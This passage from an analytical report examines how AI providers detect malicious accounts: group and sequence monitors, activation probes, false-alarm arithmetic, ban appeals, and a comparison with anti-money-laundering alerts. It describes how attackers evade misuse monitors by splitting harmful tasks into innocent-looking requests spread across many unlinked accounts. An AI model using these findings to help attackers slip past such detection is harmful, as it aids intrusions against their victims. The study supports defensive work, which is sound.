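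These very good results did not carry over to real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each hashed IP address as an account. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6 percent. The test caught a campaign of machine-generated maths questions in 60 percent of weeks. Real traffic changes from week to week, and real users sometimes act alike for innocent reasons, such as when hundreds of students have the same homework.

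Khilar also built a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose topics differ from normal in the same direction, while discounting how unusual each account is. With every setting fixed in advance, Khilar ran it once on 17 later weeks of data. It caught the plain version of a 50-account campaign in every week, with false alarms in 1.9 percent of tests. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged one account at a time had caught almost nothing. This is the best evidence that an operator who spreads work over many ordinary-looking accounts can still be detected through the group's behaviour.

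However, the 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that worked at an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a large provider, 50 accounts would be a tiny fraction of one percent. The false-alarm rate is also less certain because tests from the same week resemble each other. Khilar calculates that zero false alarms in 960 tests from 24 weeks would show only that the true rate is below about 12 percent.

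The detector responds to coordination rather than theft. It raised an alarm every week for ten harmless accounts that were working through a standard set of school maths problems, as a company might do to evaluate a model.

Content seems more useful for finishing a search that metadata has started. When Khilar gave the system 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 percent of all the campaign's accounts. That experiment assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and had a well-chosen threshold, so real results would probably be worse. Still, it suggests that a provider could use a shared payment card to identify the first few accounts, then use similar prompts to identify the others.

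### Monitors that judge a sequence of requests

The obvious way to catch an intrusion split into small jobs is to show the monitor more than one job. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this helps. They took 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had divided into innocent-looking requests, along with 583 harmless tasks, and had a language model write the agent's replies and tool results. Monitors, which were also language models, then rated how suspicious each step was.

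With false positives capped at 10 percent of harmless conversations, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78.4 percent of harmful conversations. A monitor given the whole history caught 95.6 percent, reducing misses by about four fifths. The cap is very generous, though, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

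The monitors were much worse at detecting when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as correctly timed only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The full-history monitor did so in 16.6 percent of cases, and the best monitor in 49.5 percent. Most of the mistimed flags came too early. Poor timing is a serious flaw in a system that interrupts an agent automatically, but it matters less to a provider that only wants to know which accounts to investigate.

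Whether flagging a refusal is an error also depends on the monitor's purpose. The researchers counted any flag as a false positive if the agent had refused at the first harmful step. The monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations on most models. A provider looking for malicious customers might want some of those flags, because the user did ask for something harmful.

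A monitor can also miss attacks when it is given a long history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built two sets of 54 test scenarios, the harder of which included some attacks visible only across sessions. A monitor that judged each session separately detected about half as many attacks in the harder set as in the easier one. So did a monitor that received the full log, even though the log was well within the model's input limit. A third monitor, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, did better than both. All three used Claude models and there were few scenarios, so this is early evidence that selecting the right records matters more than keeping all of them.

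All of these monitors rely on information about which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by ignoring account data entirely and searching all traffic for requests that could be pieces of one harmful plan. It uses two encoders, programs that convert text into numbers representing its meaning. One is trained to place pieces of the same malicious plan close together, even when their topics differ. The other keeps its ordinary measure of similarity and prevents the system from flagging people who merely share an interest.

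TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of malicious intent, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent, on a collection of 3.62 million requests in which language models had split up the malicious plans. If each request had only an independent 0.2 percent chance of a false alarm, a legitimate account that sent 1,000 requests would still have an 86 percent chance of at least one, so a provider would have to require several flags before acting on an account.

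Other tests are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also built a monitor that reasons over many separate conversations, and found that attackers could still often defeat it by splitting up their requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, assuming that the provider could not link the attacker's accounts. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests, so a provider that reads every prompt still needs to know who sent it.

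### Reading the model's internal state

The strongest published results for cyber misuse come from a detector that depends entirely on content. The detector is a probe, a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a language model has, and gives every token a harm score based on that token and the text before it.

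The training data came from automated attacks on AI agents, from outside vendors and from records of deployed systems. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one harmful or harmless. The test set contained 6,282 conversations with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the same conversations as text, caught 72.7 percent. The probe flagged 5.44 percent of harmless test conversations, close to the target, but 10.83 percent of harmless chunks.

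These two false-positive rates are consistent because the false alarms were concentrated in harmful conversations. The probe flagged 21.0 percent of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harmful ones, but only 0.80 percent of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers examined the false alarms from harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful, so the automated labels had probably missed some of the misuse.

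A stricter threshold, set to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, reduced the share of harmful chunks the probe caught to 65.0 percent. The probe still caught at least one chunk in 80.2 percent of harmful conversations. The conversation figure matters more for a provider that investigates accounts, because a single correct flag may be enough to prompt an investigation.

False alarms also depended heavily on the type of work. The 5 percent threshold flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset, but 19.3 percent of a small sample of harmless conversations from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. A probe like this would rarely flag ordinary programmers but could often flag legitimate security researchers.

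The probe runs while the model generates its answer, so it needs no stored prompts. With an extra graphics processor, it reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6 percent, which weakens the argument that checking content at scale takes too much computing power. The probe's score is still derived from content, though.

### The missing comparison

The table lists the main result for each detector. Where a study tested several versions or settings, the table uses the full-history monitor from Pramod and colleagues, Khilar's group detector, and the 5 percent setting for the activation probe.

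| Detector | Data it uses | Malicious examples | Unit of decision | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Database activity | None published | Session | Not published | Not published |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool patterns and some text | Four synthetic attack patterns | Session up to a given turn | 66% | Not published |
| Liu and colleagues | Text of queries | Published extraction methods | 1,500 queries | 59% at a 5% attack share, 100% for pure attacks | 0.3% |
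| Khilar | Text of queries, by account | Public question sets added to real chats | Group of accounts over a week | 100% for plain campaigns | 1.9% |
| Pramod and colleagues | Full conversation | Synthetic split-up tasks | Conversation | 95.6% | Up to 10% |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Text of all requests | Synthetic split-up tasks | Request | Over 76% | Under 0.2% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Model activations | Automated attacks, vendor and deployment data | Conversation | 94.1% | 5.4% |

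Published false-positive rates do not show whether detectors work better with content, because they all come from detectors that use it. The studies also differ in their attacks, their legitimate users and the unit they classify. Zavrak's test of tool-call traffic with and without its text is a cleaner comparison, but its attacks came from a benchmark.

No public test appears to measure how well metadata alone identifies accounts that real intruders used. A decisive test would score the same accounts three times, using metadata alone, content alone and both together. Anthropic already has some of the data needed, from the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity. It would need to add a large random sample of other customers, plus extra penetration testers, security researchers and heavy users of coding agents, because their legitimate accounts are the hardest to tell apart from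 attackers' accounts.

If a content classifier had found most of the malicious accounts, the comparison would almost automatically favour detectors that use content. The provider should therefore report separate results for accounts it learned about in other ways, such as from a victim or another company. It should also use only the records from before anyone suspected the account, so that the detector cannot learn from the investigation or the ban.

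All accounts run by one operator should go into either the training data or the test data, not both, because otherwise a detector could do well by memorising the operator's hosting company. For the same reason, the metadata score should have two versions, one with identity and network records and one with only timing, size and structure. If only the first version worked, the provider would learn that its account checks are useful but an agent's behaviour reveals little.

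Each version should have the same false-positive rate, and measuring a low rate takes many legitimate accounts. If a detector flags none of n accounts, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 accounts. Large providers have that many, but a few of the supposedly legitimate accounts will belong to undiscovered attackers, so investigators would have to check every flagged account.

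The most informative result would be how many malicious accounts both detectors catch. Suppose the content detector catches 70 of 100 malicious accounts and the metadata detector catches 40. If all 40 are among the 70, metadata adds no new detections, though it might still be a quick way to choose which accounts to read carefully. If content missed 20 of the 40, metadata is valuable even though it is the weaker detector. Testing a combined detector would then show how many of those 20 it still catches when its threshold is adjusted to keep false alarms at the same level. A provider could publish these counts without revealing which features it uses.

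## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A detector that catches 93 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate ones would be among the better detectors tested so far. At a large provider, though, almost every account it flagged would belong to an honest customer, because honest customers far outnumber attackers.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns a detector's error rates into its precision. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The malicious accounts that the detector flags are a share bd of all accounts, and the legitimate accounts that it flags are a share (1 − b)f. So:

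precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. The detector flags 93 of those and 49,995 (5 percent) of the other 999,900. Its precision is 93/50,088, or 0.19 percent, so about one flagged account in 539 is malicious. A full-time analyst who spent half an hour on each flagged account would need more than twelve years to review them all.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to 93/999,900, or about 0.009 percent, for there to be as many true flags as false ones. Improving the detection rate hardly raises precision. A detector that caught all 100 malicious accounts but still flagged 5 percent of the others would have a precision of 0.20 percent.

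Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. If a detector caught all 20 records and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be. Several of the published detectors he compared had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the 1-in-100,000 target, although a few came close to it.

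Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. He inferred from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Nobody had run such an experiment on security staff.

The base rate in the example is invented, and nobody knows the real one. With 1,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, precision would be 1.8 percent, and with 10 it would be 0.02 percent. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year are only a minimum count of such accounts at one company. Sophos (2026) notes that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records of an attack, so such assistance is probably more common than any security company can prove.

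### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each account a score, and the provider chooses the threshold score at which to raise an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate at each false-positive rate.

Alfano and colleagues' activation probe provides two points on such a curve: 94.1 percent detection at a 5.4 percent false positive rate, and 80.2 percent at a target rate of 1 percent. If the same rates held for the million accounts above, the stricter setting would miss 14 more malicious accounts and spare about 44,000 legitimate ones. The stricter setting looks like the better choice, though still only 0.8 percent of the accounts it flagged would be malicious.

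Providers need detectors that work at false-positive rates around 0.01 percent, at the far left of the ROC curve, but researchers have published almost nothing about performance there. The area under the curve is a poor substitute because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the customers. Two detectors with the same area can perform very differently at the thresholds a provider could use.

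### Adding a second stage

A provider can check the flagged accounts again before anyone acts. Suppose a classifier reads the accounts' stored text, catches 90 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, about 84 of the 93 true flags and 500 of the 49,995 false ones remain. Precision rises to 14 percent, and the analyst could finish in under two months. The classifier also has to read only 5 percent of all accounts.

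Independence means that a legitimate account flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other legitimate account to be flagged by the second. This is doubtful, since a penetration tester may run parallel agents all night, which looks odd in the metadata, and have them write exploits, which looks malicious in the text.

Suppose 5,000 of the legitimate accounts do security work. The first stage flags 80 percent of them and the second would flag 20 percent, while the stages' overall false-positive rates remain 5 and 1 percent. If the two stages' errors are independent within each group, the security accounts produce 800 false flags and the other legitimate accounts about 416. The total rises from 500 to roughly 1,200, and precision falls from 14 percent to about 6 percent.

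The relation between the two stages' errors affects the number of false flags much more than the number of true ones. Whatever that relation is, the two stages together will catch between 83 and 90 of the 100 malicious accounts, but the number of false flags could be anything from 0 to 9,999.

A provider should therefore measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on legitimate accounts that the first stage has already flagged. A rate measured on random customers can be far too low. For instance, the activation probe flagged harmless conversations from a security-testing company over 30 times as often as harmless coding sessions, though the sample from that company was small.

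### What each mistake costs

Whether a one-in-seven chance of malice is enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that an account is malicious, C_FP the cost of acting against a legitimate customer, and C_FN the cost of leaving a malicious one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

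Suppose a wrongful ban costs $1,000 in lost work, lost business and support time, and an attacker who keeps the account does $9,000 of damage. A ban is then justified when the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is above 1,000/10,000, or 10 percent. An identity check might cost an honest customer $10 worth of time and prevent a third of the damage, $3,000. Its threshold is 10/3,010, or about 0.3 percent. The check prevents much less damage than a ban, but far weaker evidence justifies it because it costs honest customers so much less.

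The identity check also raises the threshold for a ban, because a ban now has to be better than the check as well as doing nothing. Compared with the check, a ban prevents $6,000 more damage if the account is malicious and costs $990 more if it is not, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 990/6,990, or about 14 percent. The flagged accounts in the two-stage example would barely reach that level if the errors were independent. With the security customers included, they would fall well short, and the provider should ask for identification instead.

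These comparisons use the average probability across all flagged accounts. An account that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be malicious than the average, so a provider that bans every flagged account because the average is high enough will ban some people it should not. To decide which accounts to ban, the provider needs an estimate of p for each one.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the customer loses. An advertising network that wrongly rejects a click can refund a small sum, and a bank can have an analyst look at an alert before the customer notices anything. Wrongly suspending an account can do much more harm. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, describes a developer who lost a Google account in November 2026 while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Google said the mistake came from its systems for spotting hijacked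 accounts and had nothing to do with AI use, and it restored the account within a day. Google says it normally warns users who misuse Antigravity or its Gemini models, and then disables only that service. Losing a whole Google account is worse than losing a coding tool because the user can also lose email, photos and the means to reset other passwords.

In the formula, the losses from a miss fall mostly on the victims of the intrusion, and the losses from a false alarm fall mostly on the wrongly banned customer. A provider that counted only its own losses could set the threshold too high or too low, depending on which group's losses it neglected more.

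### Waiting for more evidence

A provider can also keep watching an account and combine the evidence over time. This is easiest to do with odds, the probability that the account is malicious divided by the probability that it is not. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears among malicious accounts divided by how often it appears among legitimate ones. In the two-stage example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first flag multiplies them by 0.93/0.05, or 18.6, and the second by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The final odds are about 0.17, which corresponds to the same 14 percent probability as before.

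A common mistake is to treat a classifier's score as the real probability that an account is malicious. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of malicious and legitimate accounts, a well-calibrated score of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1 in that mixture. At a real base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds are 99 to 9,999, so the probability is about 1 percent. A provider that put the raw score into the cost formula would ban people who are almost certainly legitimate users.

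Suppose a warning sign appears on 30 percent of days for malicious accounts and 3 percent of days for legitimate ones. A day with the sign multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 10, and a day without it multiplies them by 0.7/0.97, or 0.72. On a logarithmic scale, the first adds 3.3 bits and the second subtracts 0.47. The log odds therefore rise by about 0.67 bits on an average day for a malicious account and fall by about 0.36 for a legitimate one.

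| Probability of malice required | Evidence needed | Average wait, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 bits | 10 days |
| 10% | 10.1 bits | 15 days |
| 50% | 13.3 bits | 20 days |
| 90% | 16.5 bits | 25 days |

A mild response can therefore begin much sooner than a ban, but even ten days is far too slow to stop an intrusion like the three-hour one linked to ShinyHunters. Checking every hour helps only if each check adds new evidence. A tester's overnight scan may produce the same warning sign eight hours in a row for the same innocent reason, and a detector that multiplied the odds of a crime by ten each time would soon calculate a probability close to 100%.

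The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard version of this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The tester sets two limits, acts when the accumulated likelihood ratio passes the upper one, clears the subject when the ratio falls below the lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 legitimate accounts and a 10 percent chance of a miss gives an upper limit of 9,000 and a lower limit of 0.1.

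Clearing an account for good is risky, though, because a thief may steal its key the next day. If the provider instead kept adding up the evidence, months of honest use could hide the later misuse. A related method, the cumulative sum test, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative.

The drawback is that every honest account will eventually cause a false alarm. If days are independent and the alarm threshold is 13.3 bits, this happens on average no more than once in about 10,000 days per account. That rate is low for one account, but a million accounts could still produce up to 100 false alarms a day.

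### Outside the laboratory

All of these calculations assume that the provider knows how often legitimate customers show each sign. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, even though researchers had published many. Part of their answer was that errors do more harm in security than in other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses almost nothing when it recommends the wrong book, but a false security alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

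Sommer and Paxson pointed out that normal network traffic varies enormously, that researchers have little public data to train on, and that sound tests are hard to design. Machine learning is generally better at finding activity that resembles its training examples than at finding something new. Even when a detector correctly identifies unusual activity, someone has to determine whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap, and recommended aiming a detector at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack.

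AI agents have widened this gap for security companies. In one week of June 2026, Sophos looked at which of its rules for blocking intruders had fired because of AI agents on customers' Windows computers. By number of machines affected, 56.2 percent of the blocks were for accessing credentials and 28.8 percent for running suspicious commands or programs. The most common credential rule catches programs that decrypt a browser's stored secrets. One of the things that triggered it was a popular add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code operate a browser.

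Another rule, more than five years old, flagged commands formatted in an odd way that attackers had used as a mild disguise. AI agents format commands in much the same way, and Sophos has since adjusted the rule. Sophos thinks other rules should keep blocking agents, because decrypting browser credentials is risky whoever does it. This is sensible for a company that protects computers, but a provider trying to identify criminals would have to count the same alert as a false positive. The percentages describe only the machines on which a rule fired, so they do not give a false-positive rate.

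Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a longer period, from July 2025 to June 2026. Of 86 cases that the company's response team had tagged as involving AI, reviewers confirmed 34 as hostile. Another 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural detections, and 27 merely contained an AI keyword. The tag's precision was 40 percent, far better than in the invented example, but these cases had already gone through Sophos' detection and triage. Nearly all the hostile cases involved criminals passing off malware as AI software. Sophos confirmed no intrusion in which an agent did most of the work with little human involvement, the kind a provider would most want to find.

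Legitimate security work can cause the same confusion at a provider. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* that a security researcher used OpenAI's service while reverse-engineering his own Samsung television. In October 2026 OpenAI deactivated his account, which held about $500, for "Cyber Abuse". It restored the account and apologised 11 days later. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, reports that OpenAI called its blocks on such work accidental. It is unclear whether the researcher's prompts, his account's behaviour or both triggered the ban.

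### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and from the January 2026 and July 2026 updates of the latter.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
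| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, become more generous on appeal, or both. The bans also cover much more than cyberattacks. Grounds for a ban include repeated breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. The figures therefore can't be used to calculate the precision of a behavioural intrusion detector.

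The 0.37 percent figure is also a poor estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because only 3.5 percent of the bans in that period led to an appeal. Some honest customers will have opened another account, switched to a competitor or never found the form, which Anthropic makes available only to users who log in with the banned account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and resellers can abandon fake accounts by the thousand, but the true share depends heavily on how many customers were wrongly banned and never appealed.

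Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal, especially if they rely on the same evidence that led to the ban. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had deactivated accounts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the bug had affected some accounts and told users still locked out to open a support ticket. There is also some error in the other direction, because a provider may reverse a correct ban to give a customer a second chance.

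Providers correct some mistakes without an appeal. OpenAI reported on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly and that it was restoring them, but did not say how many. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, dates the incident to June 5 and 6, 2026. A count of successful appeals could miss every account restored this way.

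OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic about bans in general. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, those data cover only users in the EU, count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content. Dividing one of the totals by another would therefore not give a reliable error rate.

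A provider could estimate the error rate of its bans much more accurately by having reviewers who had not worked on the original decisions check a random sample, whether or not the customers had appealed. If 20 of 1,000 bans were wrong, the error rate would be about 2 percent, give or take 1 point. Sampling the bans for cyber misuse separately would give the precision of that part of the system. The provider could then divide the estimated number of wrongful cyber bans by its number of legitimate accounts to get the false-positive rate, which can't be calculated from the published counts.

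## Money-laundering monitoring as a comparison

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Few of their customers launder money (move criminal proceeds to make them look legal), but the law requires banks to monitor all of them and report suspicious activity. Governments and researchers have published a good deal about what happens to those reports, while AI providers publish very little about what happens after they flag an account.

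### From customer check to police search

When a company opens an account, the bank checks the identities of the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank also considers what activity is normal for that kind of business. For example, it would expect cash deposits most days from a bakery but not from a software consultancy.

Software then compares the customer's transactions with a set of rules. Many of these come from typologies, which are patterns of behaviour associated with known schemes. One typology is structuring, or "smurfing", in which a launderer splits a large sum into cash deposits below $10,000 because US banks must report larger ones. A bank might write a rule that raises an alert when a customer makes three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. The rule would flag a launderer who deposits $9,500, $9,200 and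 $9,700 in one week, but also a restaurant that deposits similar amounts from its takings in a busy month.

An analyst looks at the alert, reads the customer's file, perhaps asks the customer a question, and either closes the alert or writes a suspicious activity report. In the United States, the report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office. A total of 464 police, regulatory and security agencies can search FinCEN's database.

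*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains why the US has two kinds of report. Banks file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction over $10,000, however innocent. Launderers easily got around that fixed limit, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report and deliberately left "suspicious" vague. A vague standard is harder for launderers to evade, but a bank can never be sure that it has reported enough.

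The dollar limits affect the number of cash reports much more than the number of suspicious activity reports. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, banks must generally file a suspicious activity report for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. In 2018, doubling this limit and the one for cash reports would have reduced cash reports by 65 percent and suspicious activity reports by 21 percent.

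### Typologies and their AI counterparts

Several banking typologies resemble things that AI providers have found on their own platforms. Each also has an innocent explanation at an AI provider.

| Banking typology | Nearest AI counterpart | Innocent version at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring: deposits just below a reporting limit | Work split across accounts so that each stays below a volume limit | A company gives every developer an account |
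| Mule account: someone lets criminals pass money through their account | A stolen API key or a rented account | A contractor uses a client's key |
| Nested correspondent banking: a foreign bank lets other banks use its account at a larger bank | A proxy reseller | A routing service for developers |
| Dormant account that suddenly handles large sums | A quiet account that suddenly runs dozens of agents | A product launch |

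Structuring is easier to detect than work split across AI accounts because a bank can look for it by adding up deposits. Nine deposits of $9,000 total $81,000 whichever branches they went through, so the bank only has to establish that they belong to one customer. An AI provider can add up the requests from nine accounts too, but the total won't show whether nine small technical jobs make up one intrusion. The comparison fits distillation campaigns better, because their operators want a large total number of requests. US law also makes structuring a crime in itself, even if the money was earned legally, whereas spreading API work over several accounts at most breaks the provider's terms.

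Some money mules are dupes, but many know that the money isn't theirs, so closing a mule account often removes an accomplice. A company whose key has been stolen, however, is a victim and needs a new key rather than a ban.

Nested banking is the closest of the four parallels. A large bank processing payments from a foreign bank has not checked that bank's customers, just as an AI provider has not checked the customers of a reseller. However, a payment message normally includes the names of the sender and recipient, while a reseller's request need not name anyone.

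When a dormant account becomes active, its later transactions are usually what make it suspicious. *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, simulated ten types of money laundering. Their warning signs included new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour, rapid movement of funds, and deposits and withdrawals of similar size. Few customers have an ordinary reason to receive $50,000 and send all of it on within the hour, but many have an ordinary reason to start making a lot of requests to a language model.

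The biggest difference is that a bank sees the sender, recipient and amount of every transfer, while an AI provider sees only an account's dealings with the provider itself. Launderers also want their money back at the end, so investigators have a path to follow. The victim of an intrusion usually isn't a party to the requests an AI provider sees, and the stolen data may never pass through the model. A payment between two bank accounts is a recorded link between them, whereas a provider that links two accounts because they share a payment card is inferring who runs them.

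### How many alerts lead anywhere

The most cited figures on yield come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks. The institute represents large banks and wants lighter rules, but nobody seems to have published a better count. In 2017 the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that median held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

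The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work. That is about $3,750 per suspicious activity report, although the money also paid for customer checks and 5.2 million cash reports.

An investigator can find a report in the database and use it without contacting the bank, so a low follow-up rate does not prove that the other 96 percent of reports were useless. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives more favourable figures. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year, and agencies searched the database more than 63.9 million times. The main suspect was the subject of at least one filing in 88.6 percent of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

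The share of suspects with filings is hard to interpret because FinCEN does not say how many comparable people who were not suspects also had them. Two thirds of the main suspects had a cash report, but so would anyone who runs a busy cash business. The IRS traced only 11.7 percent of its criminal investigations to a filing, and about nine tenths of those filings were suspicious activity reports. So roughly one IRS criminal investigation in ten began with a bank's suspicion.

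According to FBI figures, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named someone under investigation in the five programmes that FinCEN lists, which include complex financial crime and international terrorism. That is 0.4 percent of a year's reports, though other agencies also use the reports and some become useful years later.

Bank records seem to help most when the police already have a name. Under the US 314(a) programme, investigators sent banks the names of 6,883 suspects in fiscal 2025 and got 64,259 matches, about nine for each suspect. Linking accounts at an AI provider is likewise far easier when one offender is already known.

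More reports do not reliably produce more convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compares the number of reports in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014, taken from a 2017 Europol study, with convictions over the following years. Averaged over countries and years, there were 231 reports and about one conviction for every 100,000 people.

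In the initial analysis, countries with more reports had more convictions, with diminishing returns. But reports and convictions both rose over the period, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after comparing each country with itself and allowing for this common trend. This does not show that reports have no effect, and the data exclude people whom a report helped convict of a crime other than money laundering.

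### What counts as a false alert

People in the industry often say that over 90 percent of alerts are false, and BIS cites a figure of up to 95 percent for many banks. The Bank Policy Institute's numbers are compatible with this. Its 16 million alerts led to 640,000 reports, so if each report covered one alert, 96 percent of alerts led to no report. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because one report can cover several alerts.

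The claim describes the share of alerts that are wrong. It is easily misread as describing the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate cases flagged and could still be tiny. BIS's own report defines the false-positive rate this way in its glossary, but its results use the term for the share of flags that are wrong.

An alert counts as "false" if an analyst closes it without filing a report. The customer may still be guilty, since some launderers presumably have a plausible story. The Bank Policy Institute stresses that a filed report is not a legal judgment that a crime took place. A bank could therefore reduce its share of false alerts to zero by filing a report on every alert, without catching any more criminals.

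An AI provider would have the same problem if it measured its detector by the share of flagged accounts it later banned, because that share would rise if its reviewers became less careful.

### The crying-wolf model

Takáts's paper explains why banks might report transactions that they don't think are laundering. In his model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

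Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks are right 90 percent of the time. Then 90 of the laundering transactions look suspicious, and so do 990 of the legitimate ones. Checking a transaction costs $1 and reporting one costs $50. The government uncovers the truth about 5 percent of the transactions the bank does not report.

Reporting a transaction is worthwhile for the bank when

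q × I × F > c

where q is the probability that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. Of the 8,920 transactions that look innocent, 10 are laundering, so q is 10/8,920. With I at 5 percent and c at $50, the bank will start reporting innocent-looking transactions when the fine passes $892,000.

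| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $14,000 | Skips the checks and reports nothing | No reports |
| About $14,000 to $892,000 | Reports the 1,080 suspicious transactions | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports all 10,000 transactions | 1% |

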